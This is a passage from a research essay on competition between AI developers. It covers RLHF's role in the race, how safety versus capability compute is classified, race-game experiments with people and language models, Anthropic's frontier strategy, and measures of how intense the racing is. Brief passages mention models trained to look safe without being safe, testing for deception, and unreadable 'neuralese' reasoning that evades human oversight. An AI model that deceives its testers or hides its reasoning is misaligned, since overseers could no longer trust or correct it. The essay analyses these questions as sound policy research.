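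OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. The New York Times reported the next month that Google's management had declared a "code red" over it. Google was clearly reacting to a rival, so ChatGPT helped drive the race. It is less clear how much human feedback contributed to that reaction, since ChatGPT was also free, easy to use and built on a stronger model than the original GPT-3.

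The third premise is weaker. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that other researchers would have developed RLHF anyway as language models became more valuable. This is plausible, because any company selling a chatbot wants it to follow instructions. He also warned of an overhang, in which holding back a technique lets unused abilities build up until someone releases them all at once. Delaying RLHF by a year might have slowed the race by much less than a year, because developers would have kept building larger models in the meantime.

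On the fourth premise, Christiano argues that researchers needed this basic technique before they could study harder alignment problems. Critics answer that training a model to please human judges can teach it to look safe without being safe. The two sides therefore disagree about the value of the safety work as well as the harm from the lost time.

The history of training models with human feedback is good evidence that safety work can produce a product that drives a race. It is weaker evidence that safety researchers could have slowed the race much by avoiding this work, since their commercial colleagues had strong reasons to do it themselves.

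### Safety work with little effect on capability

Testing a finished model for deception or protecting it from theft gives rivals little to fear or copy. Some safeguards even slow down the developer that adopts them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of avoiding "neuralese", internal reasoning that people cannot read. A developer that avoids it may get less capability from the same compute.

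Safety research can speed up a race indirectly. In Gan's model, labs respond to better safety research by going faster, which cancels part of its benefit. Working safeguards may also let a company release a model it otherwise couldn't, and use the revenue to buy more compute.

Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to separate safety from capability statistically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used many general tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on safety tests correlated with it. The correlation was strong for many safety tests, including some of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, so a developer could present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, was much less closely related to capability.

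The correlations show which tests are poor evidence of safety progress separate from capability gains, but not which research speeds up a race. A method for making models truthful might leave capability unchanged even if more capable models tend to be more truthful, and a method that improves a score unrelated to capability might still make a product much easier to sell. More recent proposals mostly classify the research itself instead of comparing test scores.

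### Where does capability work begin?

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability compute, which suggests that it would count a project aimed mostly at safety as safety compute, even if it also improved capabilities. Anthropic's 6 percent would probably be lower under Dean and Larsen's rule.

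Small changes in how research is classified can greatly change the reported figures. In Dean and Larsen's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research and 4 percent for other research. Relabelling one sixteenth of the capability research would double the reported share of other research to 8 percent, with no change in the work itself. This could happen without deliberate deception, because a team whose work has several purposes can honestly report the more convenient one.

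Interpretability research studies how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, and its effect on capability is hard to predict. A study of a small model can help others improve models even if it uses little compute and may seem to have no effect on capability. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), for example, Fu, Dao and colleagues drew on induction heads, a mechanism that interpretability researchers at Anthropic had described, to help design a language model that could generate text faster. A strict reading of "any" would count most interpretability as capability work, since almost any insight into models might help someone improve them. Elsewhere, Dean and Larsen define non-capability research more loosely, as work with "minimal" effects on capability. By that definition, a study of a small model would normally count as safety work.

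Training an agent to refuse harmful requests makes it less useful to criminals and adds little ability. But developers often teach refusal in the same training run that teaches the agent to complete tasks, and because that run improves capability, all of it would count as capability work. If a developer instead used a separate program to block harmful requests, the compute for running it would count under safeguard classifiers, which Dean and Larsen keep separate from capability research. A company under a cap on capability compute might therefore choose between these two ways of preventing the same misuse based on how each is classified.

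A better evaluation can help an auditor find a dangerous ability, but it can also help a research team improve that ability. OpenAI lists writing evaluations among the steps its researchers take to make models more capable. A test of hacking skill is safety work if only outside auditors use it, but it becomes capability work if the developer gives it to its training team as a target. Whether an evaluation counts as safety or capability work has to depend on who uses it and for what, and this can change after the company has recorded the compute.

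Dean and Larsen admit that there are many edge cases and say that the exact definition matters little as long as companies cannot use supposedly harmless compute for large capability gains. That is a reasonable priority for a limit on speed. But under a broad definition, safety work that improves products would have to share a capped budget with pure capability work, and a developer that wants to win may cut the safety work first.

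In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a way to avoid having to decide which research counts as safety work. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of compute, perhaps 25 percent, to work whose code and outputs they publish, with few exceptions. Auditors would check only that the work was published. A developer would have little reason to hide a valuable capability project in this share, because its rivals would get the results too. Any capability gains the work still produced would spread to everyone, including foreign rivals.

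### What can outsiders infer from papers, hiring and stated goals?

Papers are a biased sample of a developer's research. Developers can preserve an advantage by keeping a better training method secret, but they usually lose little by publishing a safety finding. A company could therefore publish mostly safety papers while using most of its research compute on capabilities. If it stopped publishing its training methods, it might be responding to stronger competition or trying to keep dangerous techniques from spreading.

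Hiring is harder to fake because a company has to pay the people it hires. It can also help reveal safety work that depends more on expertise than on compute, which Anthropic says its compute figures may understate. But an engineer who runs large experiments can work on safety one month and capabilities the next. Pay does not show what researchers work on either. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earned about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. That gap suggests strong competition for researchers. Headcount will also become a worse guide to the amount of research as AI agents do more of the work.

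Stated goals are most informative when they are specific. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for automated research, so outsiders can check whether it meets the target. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of five goals, but that goal is compatible with almost any division of research. Even a precise target does not prove that a developer is racing. OpenAI says it wants automated research partly to make AI cheaper and to help with alignment, and it might have chosen the same date without rivals.

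On August 7, 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so by these figures the total number of chips fell by only about 2 percent. An outsider who knew only about the restriction might have thought that OpenAI was doing much less research, when researchers had mostly moved to other models.

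Outsiders could also track the results of research instead of classifying it. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, and proposed using it to pace development. Perplexity can reveal gains from any research that improves a model's initial training, whatever the company calls that research. But it could miss gains from later reinforcement learning, which may be one of the main reasons progress has sped up since 2024.

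## Does being close to the frontier make developers take more risks?

A developer close to the frontier has a real chance of being first, and usually so do some of its rivals. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a small lead is dangerous because the leader has to give up safety to stay in front. Economists who study patent races have mostly looked at effort rather than safety, and their models suggest that the gap between rivals can make them hurry or make one of them give up.

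### When the follower gives up

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyses two players competing for a prize they cannot share. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. If both players can foresee who will win, the loser has no reason to spend anything, so the winner has no reason to hurry.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* finds that a follower should drop out, even if it is only slightly behind, when the leader can make sure of staying ahead until the end. A follower with a chance of jumping ahead, however, competes vigorously. In AI, a new training method that let a small developer overtake a large one would be such a jump.

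Luck also keeps followers in the race. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), nobody knows how long the next advance will take. The leader tries harder than the follower, and both try harder as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same pattern in a two-stage race.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and each needs one more advance to win. Each has an even chance of winning and spends 20 on trying, so being level is worth 50 − 20 = 30 to each. The next advance decides the race, so each firm has the full 100 at stake. Now suppose the follower needs two advances and the leader only one. If the leader makes the next advance, it gets 100 and the follower gets nothing. If the follower makes it, the firms are level, which is worth 30 to each. The leader therefore has 70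 at stake and the follower only 30.

Laboratory tests give this theory mixed support. Zizzo tested the 1987 model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* (2002). Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind, and followers did not invest less as the gap widened. Tied players did invest more near the end, but players in general invested more as they progressed. The results of a later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, were closer to the theory. Tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers.

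If the theory holds for AI, developers close to the frontier should be the fastest. But this doesn't imply that they are the least careful, because the theory's models don't include danger and therefore have no safety work for developers to cut.

### When the follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies the decision about how much care to take on its own. It models two states competing to deploy a powerful technology, such as an AI weapon, that could cause a disaster for both. The states learn more about the technology over time, at a rate they cannot change. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. Deploying the most powerful version it can build is more dangerous than deploying a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

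Whether a laggard gambles depends on how capable it is and how much it would hate to lose. In a one-period version of the choice, the leader will win safely unless the laggard deploys now. The laggard values a disaster at −1 and losing at minus its enmity, which again lies between 0 and 1. If it deploys, it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and some chance of winning. If neither happens, it loses, as it would have without deploying.

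| Laggard | Enmity | Chance of winning by gambling | Expected loss if it waits | Expected loss if it gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile and capable | 0.8 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Less hostile but capable | 0.2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Hostile but weak | 0.8 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Only the hostile and capable laggard gambles while it is behind. If it catches up with the leader, it may become more careful, because it can deploy equally powerful technology with much less risk and has a better chance of being first to the safe version. In that case, a close race is safer than one in which this laggard stays behind. Catching up has the opposite effect on the other two laggards, which hold back while they are behind and start deploying when they draw level.

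The full model has many periods and lets the leader respond. A leader that expects its rival to gamble may deploy sooner, partly to end the race before the rival causes a disaster. The main results also hold when a disaster harms mainly the state that caused it and when there are more than two competitors. With three competitors, the safest arrangement is sometimes two leaders and one laggard.

To apply this to companies, we have to guess how much enmity they feel. A company that comes second can usually keep selling its products, so its enmity may be low. The danger would then grow as laggards approach the frontier. But if the company's directors believe that the first developer of superintelligence will control the world, they may be as willing to take risks as a hostile state.

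The patent models and the model of Stafford and colleagues are compatible, because close rivals may work fastest while a slightly more distant one takes the greatest risks. The size of the gap between two developers is therefore poor evidence of how careful either one is, unless an outsider also knows how the laggard would fare if it lost.

### People playing a development race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, an experiment on these choices. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company and competed against one other participant.

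In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. As in the race games described earlier, Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

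The winner then risked losing everything they had earned. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

Participants played Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their taste for risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, did not significantly predict how often they played Unsafe. These results supported neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions, which were that people would play Unsafe less often at the higher maximum risk and that their taste for risk would predict how often they played it.

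The first result is surprising because the difference in risk should have mattered a great deal. Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27 points each at the 60 percent maximum and about 7 at the 90 percent maximum. But even at 90 percent, a player who expected the rival to always choose Unsafe would earn slightly more from Unsafe than from Safe. Some participants may therefore have chosen Unsafe because they did not trust their opponents, although we can't determine their reasons from the payoffs alone.

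Fernández Domingos and Han added the group with a 10 percent maximum after seeing how people behaved in the first two groups. This group played Unsafe more often, 64 percent of the time. The difference is just significant (p = 0.049 against either of the other groups, after correcting for the number of comparisons), but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers recruited this group at a different time and from a different mix of countries. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

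### Did falling behind make people less careful?

The claim in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after their predictions failed. They predicted each choice from the second round onwards using the maximum risk, what the player and the rival did in the previous round, how far ahead or behind the player was going into that round, and, in some versions, the player's first move.

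The clearest finding is that people were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002 in the fullest version of the model). For someone who had just played Safe and was otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the rival's Unsafe choice raises the chance of playing Unsafe from 50 to 65 percent.

Position had a weaker effect. Players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A one-step lead would lower a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 43 percent. Leaving out the player's first move shrank the coefficient to −0.238, and it was no longer significant (p = 0.113).

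These figures for position also apply only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. Adding the published coefficients gives the effect in the other cases.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +23% |

After playing Unsafe, people who were ahead were apparently more likely to play Unsafe again than people who were behind. The sums in the last three rows have no significance tests, so they don't prove that the effect reverses, but they don't fit the idea that falling behind makes people reckless. In the versions that estimated one effect of position for all cases, being ahead went with slightly more Unsafe play, but the effect was not significant at the 5 percent level.

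In the preregistered type of analysis, neither the effect of position (p = 0.064) nor that of the rival's last move (p = 0.057) was statistically significant. The evidence is still stronger for the rival's move, whose effect was positive in every version of the analysis and often highly significant.

"Drives" is also too strong a word for these results, because a player's position resulted from both players' earlier choices rather than from assignment by the experimenters. Those choices may also reflect habits that affect the next one. For example, someone who likes playing Unsafe will tend to get ahead by doing so. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of one round's action on the next.

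The rules of the game could also explain why players who were behind played Unsafe. Only winners could lose their earnings, so a player too far behind to catch up could play Unsafe without risk and earn more in every round. Such a player had a reason to play Unsafe even without any fear of falling behind. Unlike these players, a real company in second place could still suffer an accident.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment also cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking. A version in which some people developed the technology alone would come much closer to measuring this. Randomly giving some players a head start would help separate the effect of being ahead or behind from the effect of the habits that put players there.

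### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported an experiment in which seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played the same game, each against copies of itself. The paper compared 60 records per model with 340 records from the human experiment.

| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
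| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came within two percentage points of the human average, but it did not play like the humans. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but it predicted very little about GPT-5.4-nano's next move. The human players were also more varied. A computer program found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the humans, and left 13 percent of the records unsorted. Three patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records, while 52 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's fitted none.

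The researchers also ran races with three to five players, using only the two OpenAI models. In some races, an added sentence in the instructions described the company's executive as cautious or fond of risk. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices by position.

| Model and executive | Leading | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, no description | 19.7% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| GPT-5-nano, cautious | 5.9% | 14.6% | 12.1% |
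| GPT-5-nano, fond of risk | 63.2% | 54.3% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no description | 83.6% | 84.8% | 86.5% |

When GPT-5-nano is given no description of a character to play, it takes more risks when it is behind. When it is described as a risk-loving executive, it takes more risks when it is ahead. This is probably because Unsafe moves are faster, so the copy that plays Unsafe most often tends to take the lead. The same problem affects the human data, in which winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

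Adding players had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16 percent with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving had a much larger effect, raising the Unsafe rate by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points across seven models, including two outside the main comparison.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested another model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models they compared, which may have done better. The study is a useful warning against using language models in place of people in simulated races, but it provides little evidence about how companies behave.

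### Simulations with governments, spies and promises

These games leave out much that real developers can do, such as negotiating, lying and stealing from each other. The role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising allows all three. Teams play governments and technology companies that are trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn, they divide their research effort among possible advances and choose up to two other actions, some of which they can keep secret. A facilitator then decides what happens.

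Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 of these games, played between September 2020 and July 2024, in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In their experience, the companies generally ended up racing. The companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, perhaps partly because theft of models and research secrets was so common. Races often ended with two national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

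The last of these outcomes resembles the case of a hostile and capable laggard described by Stafford and colleagues, except that here the laggard attacks the leader instead of rushing out its own technology. The exercise also suggests that a narrow gap may not last long enough to reassure anyone, since one theft can change who leads.

The games are weak evidence of how often such things would happen. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper, and who filled in a record of events for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, whose members are unusually worried about AI. Players who expected a race may have acted one out. Only four games were for groups from AI companies.

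The games run by Gruetzemacher and colleagues are useful for revealing possibilities that simpler models miss. One is that a company talks about safety in public but neglects it in private, so an outsider who relied on its statements would think it careful. The researchers list this as a recurring pattern but don't say how often it occurred.

### Should a careful developer join the leaders?

Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees who wanted to put more emphasis on safety, and it now competes at the frontier. Its constitution for its Claude models (2026) calls this a "calculated bet". The company argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Critics reply that this reasoning gives every developer that considers itself responsible a reason to join the race. Coxon charged that Anthropic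 was racing just as OpenAI was, which suggests that good intentions may not keep such a company from behaving like its rivals.

The argument depends first on whether powerful AI is coming regardless. No single company can prevent it, and Anthropic can fairly say that several well-funded developers would remain without it. But a new competitor can change how soon powerful AI arrives and how carefully the others work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so their objection applies even if the technology is inevitable. A year's delay could be valuable if safety researchers used it well.

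Anthropic justifies being at the frontier largely on research grounds. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that some serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers will struggle to solve them without access to such systems. This is plausible, because testers cannot learn how a strong model would deceive them by studying one that is too weak to do so.

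But safety researchers do not need to own a frontier company to study frontier models. They could work at an existing developer, governments could require developers to give them access, or a safety-focused company could stay a little behind the leaders and study models that are nearly as capable. Anthropic has a reasonable answer to each suggestion: an employer can overrule its safety team, outsiders may not be allowed to change how a model is trained, and a slightly weaker model may lack the ability that needs studying. How convincing these answers are depends partly on how much safety research Anthropic does with its access. It reported using 6 percent of its research compute for safety research, which may understate the amount it does.

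Better safety research might also encourage other developers to take risks. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, with an enmity of 0.3, a laggard is expected to hold back if deploying its best technology carries more than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. If research cuts the risk to just below that, the laggard deploys, and the overall danger rises. Much larger improvements would still make everyone safer. This is a reason to be careful about which findings to share and when, but it hardly justifies stopping the research.

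Being at the frontier may also give a company influence over standards and laws. Governments and rivals have more reason to listen to a company that builds the most capable systems than to one that only comments on them. For example, the heads of three rivals backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise conclude that the few actors with both resources and an understanding of the risks can do a great deal of good by contributing safety research or helping companies and governments coordinate, but can also do great harm by racing ahead.

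Critics can point out that a rival gives up very little by offering public support, and that a frontier company proposes rules with its own interests in mind. It may favour standards that it already meets and newcomers cannot afford. Its influence also depends on staying close to the frontier, so it has reason to keep up with rivals even when it would prefer to slow down. Anthropic could answer that a company that fell far behind would lose its influence and the revenue that pays for its research. That may be true, but it implies that competition limits how careful the company can be.

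Anthropic's early history supports both sides. According to *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It began deploying Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. This shows that a developer close to the frontier can hold back, but also that one company's restraint may achieve little, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and set off the competition anyway. By March 2024, Anthropic was announcing that Claude 3 Opus outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Advertising such results helps a company attract customers, but it also gives rivals good reason to respond.

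Adding a close rival could increase the risk considerably. In Gan's model, going from three racing labs to four raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 percent through the change in incentives alone. To offset this, the fourth lab would have to reduce the total hazard by about a sixth, for example through its safety research. In practice, the reduction would have to be somewhat larger, because Gan's labs respond to better safety research by going faster. The calculation assumes that the newcomer races as hard as the others. Stafford and colleagues also suspect that extra competitors add risk. Two evenly matched rivals may both wait, because each has a fair chance of reaching the safe version of the technology first, but that chance shrinks as others join.

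A careful newcomer might behave differently. The human experiment offers some support for this, since people were less likely to play Unsafe after their rival had played Safe. If companies respond the same way, a careful developer could make its rivals more careful, which is the idea behind Amodei's "race to the top". But the players could see each other's choices after every round, while companies see mainly what their rivals release and announce. They may not notice a rival's careful work, but they will notice a strong new model at once.

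The effect on safety therefore depends largely on how much more careful the newcomer is. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, subsidizing the more safety-conscious developer typically helped only if it was much more careful than its competitors. The effect also depends on whom the newcomer displaces. If Anthropic took customers, chips and researchers that would otherwise have gone to a less careful company, its harm to safety is smaller than the models suggest. If investors gave it money that would not otherwise have gone into AI, the harm is larger. Nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic, but the company's private decisions would provide some evidence, specifically how often it has delayed a release or a training run for safety reasons when it knew that a rival would not wait.

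## How can the intensity of competition be measured?

Outsiders rarely learn how often a company delays a training run, but they can see when it releases a model and how well the model scores. Several measures of competition rely on such public facts. But a measure is evidence of racing only if its value would be different in an industry where nobody raced, and most available measures don't meet this condition on their own.

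### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI models, into one score. A single benchmark stops being informative once every good model gets nearly full marks, so comparing models released years apart means linking easy tests to hard ones. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on each benchmark rises with its capability along an S-shaped curve:

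expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. On an invented benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, models with capabilities of 145, 150 and 155 would score 27, 50 and 73 percent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from known benchmark results. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

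When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. Developers may report only their most flattering results, so Epoch AI also uses its own tests and independent leaderboards. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so a new result can slightly change the scores of old models.

### How often the lead changes hands

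The simplest measure of competition is how long each leading model keeps its lead, counted from its release to the release of the next model with a higher score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then through June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests these figures may mean either that GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals took a long time to match or that competition has become much fiercer. But the 17 changes include every time OpenAI replaced its own model. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, the lead passed from one developer to another only nine times.

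| New leader | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 29, 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 9, 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 31, 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | at least 84 |

OpenAI held the lead for about 80 percent of the time between the first and last of these dates, even though the seven-week median suggests constant turnover.

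Some of the changes are also too small to trust. If a new model had to beat the previous leader by at least one point, the 17 changes would fall to 13, and the nine changes of developer to six. The June 2026 change would no longer count. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with 161 points, one more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data behind Epoch AI's count of 17, GPT-5.5 Pro was narrowly ahead again, and by September Fable 5 was back in front by 0.8 points, although neither company had changed its model.

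The choice of index matters too. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs a rival index, ranked Fable 5.1 first on September 4 and had the two models level five days later.

In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on that index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) lists the two models in its title as the top two on Epoch AI's index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a newer benchmark of specialised professional work.

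Even a perfect index would not solve the main problem, which is that frequent lead changes are good evidence that developers are close together but little evidence of whether that closeness makes any of them hurry. If two developers improve at the same steady rate and each releases a model every four months, on schedules set years ago that happen to be two months apart, the lead will change hands every two months even though neither pays any attention to the other. A monopolist that updated its product every seven weeks would also produce the same median tenure.

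### The gap between first and later developers

Another approach is to pick a level of capability and count the days between the first developer to reach it and the next ones. These gaps come from Epoch AI's September data.

| Score | First developer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | OpenAI, December 2024 | Anthropic, 69 days later | Google, 104 days later |
| 150 | OpenAI, August 2025 | Google, 103 days later | Anthropic, 182 days later |
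| 157 | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, 84 days later | Moonshot, 133 days later |

The second developer was about 10 to 15 weeks behind each time, with no clear trend. The exact figures depend heavily on the chosen threshold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, so lowering the threshold from 150 to 149.9 would cut Anthropic's gap from 182 days to 109.

Epoch AI has also measured crowding by counting the notable models each year that use more than a tenth of the largest training run's compute. The historical median is three. Extending the trend gives 11 in 2030, though Epoch's more extreme scenarios range from 3 to 56.

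Without racing, the gap between developers would depend on how much compute each had and how easily it could learn from the leader. A fast follower might stay three months behind for years without ever cutting a safety test. A wide gap doesn't prove that developers aren't racing either, since one that is far behind may be hurrying as much as it can.

### The interval between releases

Release dates are easy to collect and give an impression of haste. Between May 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic released seven main versions of its Opus model. The first three intervals between releases averaged 86 days and the last three averaged 56, which might suggest that Anthropic was speeding up.

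The scores of the same models suggest otherwise. Opus gained 12.0 points on Epoch AI's index over the first three intervals, or about 17 points a year, and 6.6 points over the last three, or about 14 a year. Anthropic was releasing smaller improvements more often. A company can halve its release interval by splitting each improvement in two, and it may do this to please customers even if it has no rivals.

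Clusters of launches are also hard to interpret. In July 2026, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot all launched models within nine days. Artificial Analysis found that six developers then had a model scoring above 50 on its index, up from two in early June. Fable 5 still led, but by one point instead of four. The timing could reflect intense competition, but companies that copy each other's methods and receive the same generation of chips at about the same time would also tend to finish their models together.

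The latest intervals between model releases do not suggest a sudden rush. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026. That was about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. Earlier in the year, only four weeks separated two of OpenAI's record-setting models.

### The lag of open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, or parameters, so that anyone can run or modify the models. The lag of these open-weight models is the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open one matching it. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to score as high.

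That model was slower than average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 estimate. The average gap in score was 8 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the best closed models take almost seven months to gain that much, so the size of the lag depends on how it is measured. The scores may also understate the true gap, because Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks.

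A short lag puts pressure on leading developers, since customers can soon get similar abilities more cheaply. But followers can keep the lag short without racing, for example by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI thinks this might make training several times more efficient, though the evidence is patchy. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude.

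The lag also depends on which companies publish their weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek's open release as a reason. This was a response to a rival, but it changed how Baidu distributed a model, which doesn't necessarily make development faster or less safe. If a leading developer made the same choice, the lag could disappear immediately, even if no one's research had changed.

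### Time spent on safety testing

Testing time is the measure closest to the definition of racing, because cutting it directly reduces safety effort. It is most naturally measured as the number of days from when testers receive a nearly final model to its release. Without racing, a developer would stop testing when another week no longer reduced expected harm enough to justify the wait, regardless of any rival's release date.

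Many of the figures on shortened testing have no first-hand source, so they can't establish a trend. Announcements tend to name the testers but not how long they had. For example, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists the AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside evaluators of Anthropic's November models but gives no dates for their work.

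Even with reliable dates, a shorter testing period could have causes other than competition. A company that automates its tests may do more of them in two weeks than it used to do in two months, and a small update may need less testing than an entirely new model. Release intervals do not show how long each model was tested, because a company can release a model every four weeks and still test each one for eight weeks by overlapping the tests. Stronger evidence of competitive pressure would be a company that planned eight weeks of testing but stopped after four because it learned that a rival was about to launch.

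### The delay between internal use and release

A developer's staff may use a model for weeks or months before the public can. Outsiders usually know when a model was released but not when internal use began, though they can sometimes work out a minimum delay. Epoch AI lists a publication date of December 20, 2024 and a release date of April 16, 2025 for OpenAI's o3, so OpenAI had some version of the model at least 117 days before selling it. OpenAI tightened security around Astra on August 7, 2026 and began releasing it in early September, a delay of at least four weeks.

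These delays can change who seems to be ahead. If the index had counted o3 from December, o1 would have led for three days instead of 98, and Google would not have taken the lead the following March. The version of o3 that OpenAI announced may have differed from the one it released, but the example shows how much a public index can miss. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic produced a higher figure on the company's own version of the index than Anthropic had published. According to Globaia, this was mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models.

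The length of the delay is an ambiguous sign of competition. A short delay might mean that a developer rushed its model out to beat a rival, while a long one might mean that it tested the model carefully or kept it to itself to speed up its own research. A developer without rivals could also choose either, depending on how it weighed earlier income against more testing. An outsider would need to know what the staff did with the model during the delay before concluding anything about racing.

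### Two records on one day

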